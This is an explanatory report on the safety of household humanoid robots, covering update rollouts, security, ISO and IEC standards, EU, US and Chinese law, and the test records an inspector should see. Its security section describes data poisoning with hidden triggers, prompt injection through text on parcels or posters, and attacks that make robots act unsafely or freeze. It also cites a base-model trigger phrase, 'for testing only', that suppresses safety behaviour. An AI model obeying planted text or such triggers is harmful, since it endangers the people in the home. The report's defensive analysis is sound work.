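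Releasing an update to a small group of homes first is a poor way to find out whether it makes severe injuries more likely. If such injuries normally occur once in a million tasks and the update makes them five times as likely, the group will probably have none in ten days. Near misses can give an earlier warning if the robots or operators record them. The choice of homes also matters. 1X gave priority to its own employees for the first robots off the production line, which is a sensible first stage, but people who work for a robot company may know what to keep out of a robot's way.

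Rollback means returning to the previous software version, which the robot keeps in storage. The robot switches back when it is parked and empty-handed. Ando proposes that makers report how often this succeeds. A robot that rolls back must keep its list of barred rooms and its record of contaminated cloths, even if the newer software saved them in a different format. If the update fixed a security hole, rollback may reopen it. Makers can avoid this by delivering security fixes separately from new policies. They should also retest the old version if someone has fitted a different hand since the robot last ran that version.

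### Security and misuse

A household robot combines the security problems of a networked camera with those of a machine that can move. The simplest attack is to log in as the owner. NEO's owners can control it from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual reality headset, so a stolen password could let a stranger see inside the home and use the robot's hands there. A former partner who still has access wouldn't need any hacking skill. The maker should require a second proof of identity for remote control and make it easy to remove old users.

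The robot's security also depends on the servers that process its images and send its updates. An intruder who controlled such a server could watch many homes or send commands to many robots. Encryption protects data in transit, and a robot can check a digital signature before it installs an update, but neither helps if the intruder has the company's keys. McGee adds that recordings may be subject to subpoenas and search warrants.

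Other attacks target the model itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) surveys attacks during training and while the robot is running. Researchers have induced unsafe actions in robots run by language models. Attackers can use text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints. Some attacks make the robot freeze, which can be dangerous if, for example, it is holding a heavy pan over someone's feet.

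In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. The policy may behave normally until a particular object or situation triggers the harmful behaviour, so ordinary tests can miss it. Li and colleagues note that developers often gather demonstrations from diverse sources, which may not have been vetted. A manufacturer that trains on recordings from customers' homes has a similar problem, because a recording from one home can influence robots in all the others. The manufacturer needs to know where each recording came from and be able to retrain without it.

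A robot that reads can also mistake text in the room for an instruction. It should treat words on a parcel or a poster only as information about the object. Language models don't reliably distinguish information from instructions, so the robot needs a check outside the model that accepts commands only from people authorized to give them.

No single defence covers all of these attacks. The most dependable protection against physical harm is to keep the protective functions on a separate circuit that no one can change over the network. Its force and speed limits should apply equally to the policy, the owner and a 1X operator. A switch that physically disconnects the robot's radios would let a family end remote access without trusting any software. The coloured ear rings also need protection, because if ordinary software controls them, an intruder who takes over that software could watch without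 changing the colour.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

The best-known leak of pictures from a home robot involved images collected for training, not a hack. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, some of which ended up in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. SMARTmania reports that the testers had agreed to the data collection, and that iRobot and the labelling firm both called the sharing a breach of contract. When MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in 2022, iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the firm.

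That removed one contractor, but any maker that sends pictures to human labellers takes the same risk. Blurring would help only if it happened before the labellers received the pictures. Blurring on the robot itself is safest because the original never leaves the home. An inspector should ask 1X where NEO's blurring takes place and who can see the unblurred video.

In May 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through at least one of them, Australia's ABC News reported that October. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused from other services and promised a security update. The vacuums could film, speak and move around the floor, but a humanoid under an intruder's control could also open the front door.

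## What standards and law require now

Few of the measures discussed so far are compulsory. Most detailed rules for robots are voluntary standards written by committees of engineers, companies and public bodies. Laws usually require a product to be safe and leave much of the detail to standards. Even where no law requires a standard, companies have little choice but to follow it once customers or regulators demand certification, as Carole Franklin notes in ZDNet Korea.

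### ISO 13482 and its revision

The closest thing to a safety standard for home humanoids is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers three kinds of robot, and a machine such as NEO would count as one of them, a "mobile servant robot". BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* includes household tasks such as fetching drinks, opening doors and picking things up off the floor, which are close to what makers now promise.

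The standard is based on a risk assessment. The maker identifies hazards and reduces each one, first through the design, then through protective measures, and finally through information for the user. To prevent crushed fingers, for example, a maker could fit weaker motors, add a monitored stop, and warn owners to keep children away from the elbow joint. The intended users can be of any age or ability, and the assessment covers pets and property "where appropriate".

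ISO 13482 does not give a complete set of contact limits. ISO notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed in 2014. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for factories two years later, but these were meant for adults at work, so makers of home robots still have to justify their own limits.

A technical report that ISO published in 2020 describes methods for testing robots against ISO 13482, but the manufacturer decides which tests and settings apply, and its risk assessment may justify different ones. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the standard after testing very different things, and an inspector who hasn't seen their risk assessments can learn little from the claim.

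The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve it (ISO, 2026). Intertek, a test laboratory, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but there was no confirmed record of publication by October. Until there is one, the 2014 edition remains the current standard.

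An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), shows what is likely to change. It adds clauses on cyber security and data protection, and it no longer covers robots that carry people. Other clauses cover autonomous decisions, instability while carrying a load, power failure, stopping and force control. Robots that only clean floors fall under other standards, but a robot with several uses is covered if at least one of those uses is within the draft's scope.

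The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets or property. If the final text keeps that wording, the new edition may cover injuries to pets and damage to property less fully than the old one.

The draft also warns makers to check whether some of the data in other standards suits older people and children. One of those standards, ISO 13855, gives the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, which a running child can exceed.

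For protective functions, the draft follows the approach of ISO 13849, which grades reliability in performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. Severity, probability and the chance of avoidance determine the level the function must reach. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures must satisfy

10<sup>−7</sup> ≤ failures per hour < 10<sup>−6</sup>

If 10,000 robots each run four hours a day, together they run 14.6 million hours a year. A force limit at level d could then fail dangerously about 1.5 to 15 times a year across all of them. Each failure would hurt someone only if the robot needed the limit before anyone noticed the failure.

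Requiring a performance level is a strong safeguard for a force limit, but the requirement can't be applied to the policy in the same way. A policy can pick the wrong medicine bottle even when every component works correctly, and there is no recognised way to assign a performance level to that choice.

### Does the standard avoid the hard part?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision does avoid it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety at home depends on how the robot and the people around it affect each other. If a robot hesitates in a doorway, someone may squeeze past it, which changes what the robot sees and does next. Lee says the standard and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions,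 but include no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from these interactions.

Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard should take as normal. Older people are often the main intended users of care robots, but he says the working groups that write the standard don't systematically include them.

ISO's committee does not appear to have replied to Lee in public, but its documents partly address the criticism. The 2020 report contains test methods, and the 2024 draft has a heading for verification and validation under most hazards, including autonomous decisions. Enforcement is also a job for governments, because the standards are voluntary. But Lee is right on the narrower point that a maker that chooses its own tests can avoid the awkward ones, such as an older person grabbing the robot's arm for support.

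He is less convincing when he says that engineers can't limit where and with whom a home robot works without making it much less useful. They can limit its tasks, even though they can't choose the family. A robot that only folds laundry still has to cope with children and clutter, but it can do far less damage than one that also carries hot drinks.

### Standards that fit only some home robots

The European version of IEC 62849, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use*, came out in January 2026. According to iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026), the standard describes how to measure performance but sets no minimum and doesn't address safety directly. A robot could therefore perform poorly on every test without violating the standard, as long as the tester followed the methods.

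The tests measure energy use and how well a robot crosses thresholds and cables, climbs ramps, avoids obstacles and finds its way home. They don't cover picking up objects. The standard applies only to robots on wheels or tracks that are at most 1.75 metres tall and 70 centimetres wide, with a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. NEO is short and slow enough but walks on legs, so the standard doesn't cover it. A wheeled robot such as Sunday's Memo is more likely to be covered.

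Safety tests could copy some useful practices from IEC 62849. Testers need at least three robots of each model, must record the software version and should test both automatic and manual modes. They keep the room at 23 degrees Celsius, give or take five, with light of about 200 lux. These rules make the results repeatable, but most of the results reveal little about how a robot would behave in a dark hallway. European countries should adopt the standard by January 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by January 2029.

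ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover industrial robots that have to balance. It was a committee draft in June 2026. According to BSI, existing industrial standards left these robots out. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the new standard, and Franklin told ZDNet Korea that they aim to publish it around May 2028.

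The draft ISO standard won't apply to homes. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482. A maker could still use the draft's methods for a household robot that falls over when it loses power. But the draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so its methods wouldn't fully cover a humanoid that people sometimes drive remotely.

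Two other documents have similar gaps. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the main standard for industrial robots, doesn't apply to consumer products. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is a working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, but it excludes those that ISO 13482 already covers. A new ISO group has begun to discuss datasets for humanoids, work that could eventually matter for generalist policies.

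### European Union: the robot as a machine

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It directly requires makers to assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements, compile a technical file and put the CE mark on the machine. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that matches the draft's clauses to the Regulation, so the final version's publication date matters to anyone who wants to sell a robot in Europe next year.

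The Regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with wifi is radio equipment. The annex in the ISO draft suggests that its writers treat service robots as machinery, which seems right for a robot with strong arms. Given this uncertainty, a maker should state in writing which law it has applied.

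Some of the Regulation's requirements suit these robots well. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Versions of safety software installed after sale must stay in a log for five years. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the maker can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

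The term "defined task" is hard to apply to a policy that accepts any sentence as an instruction. A strict reading would encourage makers to write a list of permitted uses. A maker could instead define the task as "household chores", which would make the requirement almost meaningless.

The rules on stopping are also difficult for humanoids. Normally, the machine must cut the power to its moving parts once it has stopped. If it needs power to stay stopped, it must monitor and maintain the stop. A loss of power must not create a dangerous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. The last two requirements would be hard for a two-legged robot to meet if its battery died while it was carrying a dish.

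Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For machines with such systems built in, the notified body checks only those systems.

If a robot limits its force with a conventional circuit, the maker can assess the robot without outside assessment, however unpredictable the policy may be, because the circuit doesn't learn. If the robot relies on a learned camera system to detect children and stop the arm, that system may need outside assessment. This is uncertain because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the home, but arguably not one that the maker trained once and then froze, even though its behaviour came from machine learning.

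This division rewards makers for keeping the most important protective functions simple, but it also discourages them from relying on more complex ones that would make the robot safer. If a maker relies on a semantic monitor as a safety function, for instance to detect a blanket on a heater, it may have to pay for an outside assessment. It may avoid that expense by leaving the monitor out or calling it a convenience feature. Meanwhile, the policy that put the blanket on the heater can reach the market without any outside examination.

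### European Union: AI, security and liability

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. As passed in 2024, it treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product needs outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act, which include machinery law. A household policy could easily meet the first condition, because a component can count as a safety component just because its failure would endanger people. It would often fail the second, because the maker can assess the robot without an outside assessor.

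If both conditions are met, the maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data, keep logs, and test the system's accuracy and robustness. People must be able to oversee the system and to stop it in a safe state, which is more useful for a robot than a simple off switch.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products. During the negotiations, lawmakers also debated whether to take machinery out of this part of the Act and put its AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Makers should therefore check the amended list of product laws before planning around either date.

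The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to almost any product with software and a data connection. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, products must have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Where technically feasible, makers must keep security updates separate from updates that add features, so an owner could fix a vulnerability without also accepting a new and less tested policy. The Act doesn't require makers to show that a new policy handles household objects as carefully as the old one.

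The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, affects a maker's liability after a product is sold but sets no requirements before sale. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. Software counts as a product, and a court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning.

Suppose a robot sold three years ago gets an update that makes it carry mugs faster, and the robot then scalds a child. The maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the maker controlled the update. If the family makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses. It may also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to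 prove. These rules give makers a strong reason to keep test records and old software versions, even where no safety law requires them to.

The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, fills some of the remaining gaps. It lists "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the factors in judging whether a consumer product is safe. Makers must also report to the authorities any accident that causes death or serious harm. These reports could eventually provide better injury data than the few press accounts that exist now, if owners tell makers about accidents.

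### United States: little before sale, more after it

American law has no equivalent to the EU's technical file for a home robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) doesn't approve ordinary consumer products before they go on sale. It can write a mandatory standard, but it generally has to rely on a voluntary one if that would reduce the risk enough and most makers are likely to follow it. It has no mandatory standard for home humanoids.

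The CPSC has more power once something goes wrong. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company isn't sure whether it must report, it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate. The CPSC can seek a recall, in which the company repairs or replaces the product or refunds the price. For a robot, the repair might be a software update, which could reach every home in a day but would need its own testing.

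The duty to report doesn't depend on an injury. If a maker's logs show that its robots have repeatedly turned on hobs by bumping the knobs, the maker may have to report it even if no fire has occurred. But a company that records no near misses has less to report, so the rule works best for makers that already monitor their robots well. The law also limits what the CPSC can publish about a named company's product before the company has had a chance to comment, which can delay public warnings.

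The best-known voluntary standard is UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. No federal law requires a maker to certify a home robot to it, although Intertek presents it as a North American requirement and a retailer or insurer may insist on it. Certification can provide useful evidence of electrical and mechanical safety, but a buyer should still ask which software version the laboratory tested and whether anyone tested the policy's decisions.

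There appears to be no federal or state law, and no prominent bill, that sets safety requirements specifically for home robots. A litigator writing on Mondaq in July 2026 likewise saw no coherent federal framework. That leaves much of the work to the courts, where an injured person has three main arguments:

- The design was unreasonably dangerous. The litigator expects trouble here because a policy that changes after purchase makes it hard to identify "the design". The trouble is smaller if the maker has kept the exact version that was running during the accident.
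- The particular robot was faulty, for example because a sensor failed. This is more familiar, but the sensor, the motors and the AI model may come from different companies, each of which can blame the others.
- The maker didn't warn buyers properly. This may be the easiest argument to use now, since makers know about many of the limitations and can describe them, including how the robot might topple or grip too hard.

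Privacy law adds duties that vary by jurisdiction. There are about 20 state frameworks, according to the article on Mondaq. An Illinois law requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A federal rule requires a parent's verifiable consent before companies collect data from children under 13. A household robot would struggle to obtain either form of consent before collecting data from a visiting child.

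Insurance may not cover all the harm a household robot causes. A homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury, but probably not for a claim that the robot recorded the visitor. Most cyber policies exclude bodily injury, and the maker's liability insurance may not account for a product that changes after sale. Buyers can ask their insurer what their policy covers before the robot arrives.

### China: national standards for humanoids

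China has done more than most countries to write standards specifically for humanoids. In October 2026 its market regulator announced the first six, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Sina Tech's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), five set technical requirements for the robot's body, system architecture and functions such as perception and decision-making. The sixth covers simulation platforms and how to test robots on them.

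A common simulation platform could make results from different companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to check those results against real-world trials.

The announcement focuses on capabilities and performance. It mentions safety but gives no contact limits, stopping tests or rules for updates, and it doesn't state whether the standards are mandatory. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and technical standards of this kind are usually recommended. PrimeBOT started delivering its personal robots six months before the new standards take effect, so its first customers can't rely on them.

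### What each instrument covers

The table compares how the instruments address the six limitations. A dash means the instrument has no specific requirement on that point, though a general duty to make a safe product may still cover it. The entries for the revised ISO 13482 come from the 2024 draft and could change.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Abstention | Embodiment | Household hazards | Stopping | Evaluation | Updates |
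|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Voluntary | Risk assessment of wrong decisions | Assessment of the finished robot | Listed hazards, with pets and property where appropriate | Stop functions | Maker chooses the tests | – |
| ISO 13482 revision | Voluntary; unpublished in June 2026 | Clause on autonomous decisions | Clauses on loads and stability | Listed hazards, mainly to people | Stopping, braking and force control | Verification for most hazards | Cyber security only |
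| IEC 62849:2026 | Voluntary; wheels or tracks only | – | Three robots of the model sold | – | Obstacle avoidance | Movement and energy, with no pass mark | Tester records the software version |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft; excludes homes | – | Balancing robots | – | Loss of balance or power | – | – |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | No action beyond the defined task | Risk assessment of the machine | Foreseeable hazards | Stop controls; safe loss of power | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions | Five-year log of safety software |
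| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the AI counts as high-risk; 2 August 2028 for products | Human oversight | – | Risk management | Halt in a safe state | Accuracy and robustness | Monitoring after sale |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | – | – | – | – | Security only | Security updates, normally for five years |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Through national law, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | – | – | Compensation after harm | – | Disclosure of evidence in court | Liability for updates the maker controls |
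| US consumer product safety law | Yes | – | – | Reports of serious hazards within 24 hours | – | – | Recall, possibly by software repair |
| UL 3300 | Voluntary | – | Certification of the product | Electrical and mechanical hazards | Mechanical safety | Laboratory tests | – |
| China's six humanoid standards | From 1 April 2027; probably voluntary | Decision-making performance | Requirements for the body | – | – | Simulation methods | – |

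## The documents and test records an inspector should see

Before a family uses a household robot, someone outside the company should be able to check the maker's safety claims. But European makers have to show their technical file only to the authorities, and American law requires no such file. The table lists ten inspection artifacts, which are documents, datasets, logs or test records that someone outside the development team can check. Together they would fill most of this gap.

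| Artifact | Claim it supports | Who should check it | Finding that should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-use statement | The robot keeps to the tasks its maker considers safe | Safety assessor | The robot carries out a task outside the list |
| Hazard log | The maker has found the serious hazards and acted on each | Safety assessor, with a carer or home-accident specialist | A serious hazard has no tested safeguard |
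| Body declaration | The robot on sale matches the one in the tests | Test laboratory, using a robot from normal stock | An undeclared difference affects force, speed or sensing |
| Policy and training-data record | The maker knows which model is running and what went into it | AI evaluator, in confidence | The maker can't match the model on sale to the one it tested |
| Abstention and failure-detection report | The robot holds back when it should, without constant needless questions | Robotics laboratory that writes its own requests | The robot wrongly goes ahead where a mistake could cause serious injury |
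| Home-trial report | The robot works in unfamiliar homes without harm or hidden help | Statistician with access to the robots' logs | A harmful event has no explanation, or interventions are missing |
| Force, fall and stop test records | Contacts, falls and stops stay within stated limits | Machinery test laboratory | Any result exceeds a limit in permitted use |
| Remote-operation and data record | Nobody sees or controls more than the household agreed to | Security and privacy auditor | An operator can connect without permission |
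| Change record | The evidence still applies after each update | The assessor who approved the last version | An update has no hazard test results |
| Event log on the robot | Investigators can work out what happened in an accident | Accident investigator | The log lacks the last seconds before a staged accident |

### Where the forms come from

Most of these documents and records adapt existing formats. Machine learning researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document describing what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. AI laboratories publish system cards with their large language models. These are longer and also cover the model's safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. Both formats were designed mainly for software. Ando points out that model cards don't cover the robot's body, where it works or the physical consequences of its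 actions.

One proposal is a "deployment-evidence card" on which researchers state which robot they used, where and for how long, how many trials they ran, how often people intervened, how much setup the robot needed and what fallback it uses when something goes wrong. They must also list whatever they didn't measure. This rule takes little effort to follow, and it is useful because readers may otherwise assume that the robot would have done well on a test nobody ran.

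Ando designed the card for research papers, and nobody has shown on a large scale that it predicts how well robots perform in use. Products also need a stricter rule. A paper can disclose that nobody measured contact force, but a robot that will work beside children shouldn't go on sale until someone has measured it.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, because these groups need different information. A family needs to know in plain words what the robot won't do, while an investigator needs timestamped force readings. A robot can reach a high level and still be dangerous, because the level shows only that people can find out how the robot behaves.

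The idea of an event log comes from cars. In the United States, any event data recorder in a car must store speed, braking and other readings from the five seconds before a crash. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds.

### Permitted uses and hazards

The permitted-use statement lists the tasks, rooms, loads and people for which the maker claims the robot is safe. Each entry should be specific enough to test, such as "carries lidded cups of up to 300 millilitres, no hotter than 50 degrees, on one floor" rather than "carries drinks". For each limit, the maker should state what enforces it, which might be a weight sensor in the wrist or only a line in the manual. The maker should also state what the robot does with other requests, since its policy will accept any sentence. An inspector can test this by asking the robot for 50 things that aren't on the list.

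A maker that buys its planner also has to respect the supplier's limits on its use. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for one such planner, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Carrying hot tea past a child seems to fit that description, but the card's only examples are healthcare and transportation, so Google may not have had housework in mind. A maker that builds on this planner should ask Google whether the restriction covers housework and put the written answer in the file. For the planner's known limitations, the card refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model that the planner is based on.

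The hazard log has an entry for each way the robot could hurt someone or damage something. Tsai and colleagues want any claim of protection to state the outcome protected, the evidence and assumptions behind the claim, who can change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover. Each entry should include these details, along with the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and their chance of avoiding it.

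Tsai and colleagues also list changes that a robot should be able to handle while it carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. A chair may move into its path, or a new task may arrive while it holds the drink. Someone may order it to move at an unsafe speed, its vision system may fail to detect a person, or the floor may be more slippery than expected. The entry for hot drinks should give a response and a test for each change. For example, when a new task arrives, the robot should secure the drink before starting it.

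The three groups of hazards that Sinha and colleagues describe would make good headings for the log. With those headings, it would be obvious if the log had 80 entries on collisions and none on misuse.

An inspector can also estimate how many hazards the maker has missed by having two teams list hazards independently. The total is roughly

N ≈ n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers each team found and m is the number on both lists. If the teams find 60 and 50 hazards, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 75. Together they found 70, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will think of hot tea and neither may think of a lamp cord around a pitcher. Home trials provide another check, since any near miss without an entry reveals a gap in the log.

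### The body and the policy

The body declaration identifies the robot that went through the tests. It gives the hardware version of each hand, camera, cover and motor controller, the robot's weight, top speeds and force limits, and how far each sensor may drift before the robot has to stop and recalibrate. It should also give the delay between seeing and acting. Ando's card specifies this as a P99 value, the delay that 99% of responses stay within. If a policy computes two chunks of commands a second, about 72 chunks an hour will exceed that delay.

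1X publishes some of this information for NEO. It describes a soft lattice-polymer covering, and Vargas reports that the hands have tactile sensing, force control and water resistance. An inspector would need numbers, such as how hard the fingers can squeeze, the lightest touch they can detect and how far a tendon can stretch before the grip gets worse. The published specifications can't replace a declaration, because 1X describes them in its pre-order terms as only a "general illustration".

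The policy and training-data record identifies every model on the robot by a hash, a short code, computed from the model's file, that changes if anyone alters the file. It also lists the prompts and settings, the base models, the sources of training data, the share from each type of robot, and whether the data includes failures. If people labelled the failures, the maker should report how often the labellers agreed.

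Even a careful maker can't trace all the training data behind a robot. Ai and colleagues are unusually open about π0.7. They started from Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, and added a network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. They built the separate image generator from BAGEL, a model with 14 billion parameters. But other organisations chose the original training data for Gemma and BAGEL.

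A robot can inherit a hidden trigger from its base model. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, the phrase "for testing only" suppresses safety-related behaviour. No inspector can search for every such phrase, so the maker should record the supplier and version of each base model and mark its training data as unverified. If a flaw were found in a base model, the maker would at least know which robots to fix.

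### Records of home trials and physical tests

The home-trial report has a row for every trial, with the home, the task, the software version and one of three outcomes: completed, safely abandoned or harmful. It also records near misses and every intervention, including those by a tester in the room.

Inspectors need the raw data from each test run because success rates can leave out safety violations. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark that checks complete records of simulated runs against safety rules. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In simulated tasks from RoboCasa, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A violation can be as minor as bumping another object while moving a coffee pot, so these figures aren't injury rates.

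The report also needs rows for trials that testers cut short, because counting only finished trials would leave out the most important ones. The same paper mentions an evaluation in which researchers stopped real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

The statistician checks the report for omissions by comparing it with the robots' logs and the remote-operation server. If the report lists 12 remote interventions and the server recorded 19, seven are missing. Ando also calls for evidence from time-stamped machine records wherever possible, because labels people add afterwards are less reliable.

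For each force test, the laboratory records the robot's posture, speed and load, the part that made contact, the contact area, and the peak force and pressure. It should also report each result separately, because an average can be below the limit even when one push exceeds it. For example, nine pushes of 114 newtons and one of 170 average about 120, and the limit for an adult's chest is 140.

Fall tests should cover the permitted loads and record what the robot hits and how hard. In a stop test, timing starts when a dummy enters the robot's path and ends when both the robot and its load are still. Tsai and colleagues suggest a further test of whether the robot still ends up in a safe state when testers corrupt a reading that several safeguards share, or trigger two safeguards that conflict. For example, one may require a sudden stop to protect a person while another requires a gentle stop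 to keep soup in a bowl.

### A worked abstention report

This example is for an imaginary fetch-and-carry robot. All the details and figures are invented.

- **Version:** hardware C, planner 3.2, prompt 14, action policy 2.8.
- **Permitted use:** carrying closed containers and unbreakable objects of up to 1 kilogram on one floor, including medicine bottles.
- **Source of the tests:** an outside laboratory wrote the requests after visiting 40 homes that had supplied no training data.
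- **Not tested:** requests from children under five, several people speaking at once, and languages other than English.

| Error | Count | Rate and 95% range | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went ahead with a request that needed a question or refusal | 32 of 400 | 8.0% (5.7–11.1%) | Whole range below 15% | Pass |
| Needlessly questioned or refused a valid request | 42 of 600 | 7.0% (5.2–9.3%) | Whole range below 10% | Pass |
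| Wrongly went ahead where a mistake could cause serious injury | 2 of 300 | 0.7% (0.2–2.4%) | No errors | **Fail** |
| Started a task without a request | 0 of 300 | 0% (0–1.3%) | No errors | Pass |
| Missed a failure during a task | 18 of 120 | 15.0% (9.7–22.5%) | Whole range below 25% | Pass |
| Stopped a task that was going well | 19 of 480 | 4.0% (2.5–6.1%) | Whole range below 10% | Pass |
| Dropped its load when stopping after an alarm | 3 of 121 | 2.5% (0.8–7.0%) | Whole range below 10%, with no injury or breakage | Pass |

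The first test has 50 requests in each of the eight categories that Yeke and colleagues used in RoboAbstention. The robot made the most errors, nine in 50, when several objects fitted the description.

This robot passes six of its seven tests but shouldn't go on sale, because it twice picked one of two similar pill bottles without asking. The maker could take medicines off the permitted list and add a fixed rule, outside the planner, that stops the robot from picking them up. Or the maker could improve the planner and repeat the test with 300 new requests, so that the planner can't pass by having learned the old ones. If the maker changes the prompt, the laboratory also has to repeat the first two tests.

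The limits make sense only for this permitted use. A 15% miss rate for failures would be far too high for a robot that carried open cups of hot coffee. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the requests as independent, even though they came from only 40 homes.

### Records kept after the sale

The remote-operation record lists each session, including who connected, how the owner gave them access, how long they stayed connected, and whether they took over to finish a chore or to prevent harm. The data record shows what data leaves the home, who can see it, how long the company keeps it, whether it is used for training, and how the household can withdraw consent.

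These entries need to be specific. 1X's October 2025 privacy policy, for example, lists criteria for deciding how long to keep customer data, including the company's business interest, but gives no fixed period. The record should state how many days video from inside a home is kept. The auditor should also try to connect to the robot without permission, steer it into a barred room and make it exceed its speed limit.

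The change record lists every change to a model, prompt, setting, safety monitor or piece of hardware. For each one, it gives the reason, the hazard test results, the number of robots that received the change and whether rollback worked. Ando also wants makers to report whether their safety argument is up to date. An inspector can start by checking whether the software version in each test record matches the one on sale.

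Two of Google DeepMind's model cards show why a change record should include the reasons for each change. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* (2025) lists misuse as a risk, including new ways to get around the model's safety features. The card for the model's successor, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), doesn't mention misuse. The company may have reduced the risk or simply shortened the card, and a change record with reasons would show which.

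Robot makers also need this information from their suppliers. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) gives developers the planner's version name and the month of its latest update. A robot maker also has to know what changed, and should either rerun its hazard tests or insist on a version that won't change.

The robot's event log stores the commands from the policy, the commands that reached the motors, the joint positions, speeds and forces, the planner's current step, the software version and who was in control. An investigator can compare the two sets of commands to see whether the policy commanded a dangerous movement and whether a safety filter changed it. Storing 100 numbers 100 times a second takes about 40 kilobytes a second, so a minute of data around an accident takes only 2.4 megabytes. Images need more space and reveal much more about the family, so the robot should encrypt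 them and let the owner decide who sees them.

A log modelled on a car's crash recorder would miss some household accidents. A crash triggers the recording immediately, but a blanket may catch fire an hour after the robot put it on a heater. The robot should therefore also keep a simple record of its tasks and the objects it moved over the past few weeks. To test the log, an inspector can stage a fall, cut the power as the robot lands and see what the log contains. The maker shouldn't be able to delete entries remotely.

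### What four makers publish

Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence mainly supply models, while 1X and Figure build whole robots, so the four can't all be expected to publish the same documents. The table uses public documents from the first three companies and press accounts of Figure's announcements. A dash means these sources seem to contain no equivalent, though the company may keep such a record privately.

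| Artifact | Google DeepMind | Physical Intelligence | 1X | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-use statement | On-device policy tested mainly on standing two-armed robots; planner not for safety-critical work | – | Personal, domestic use; no full list of tasks | – |
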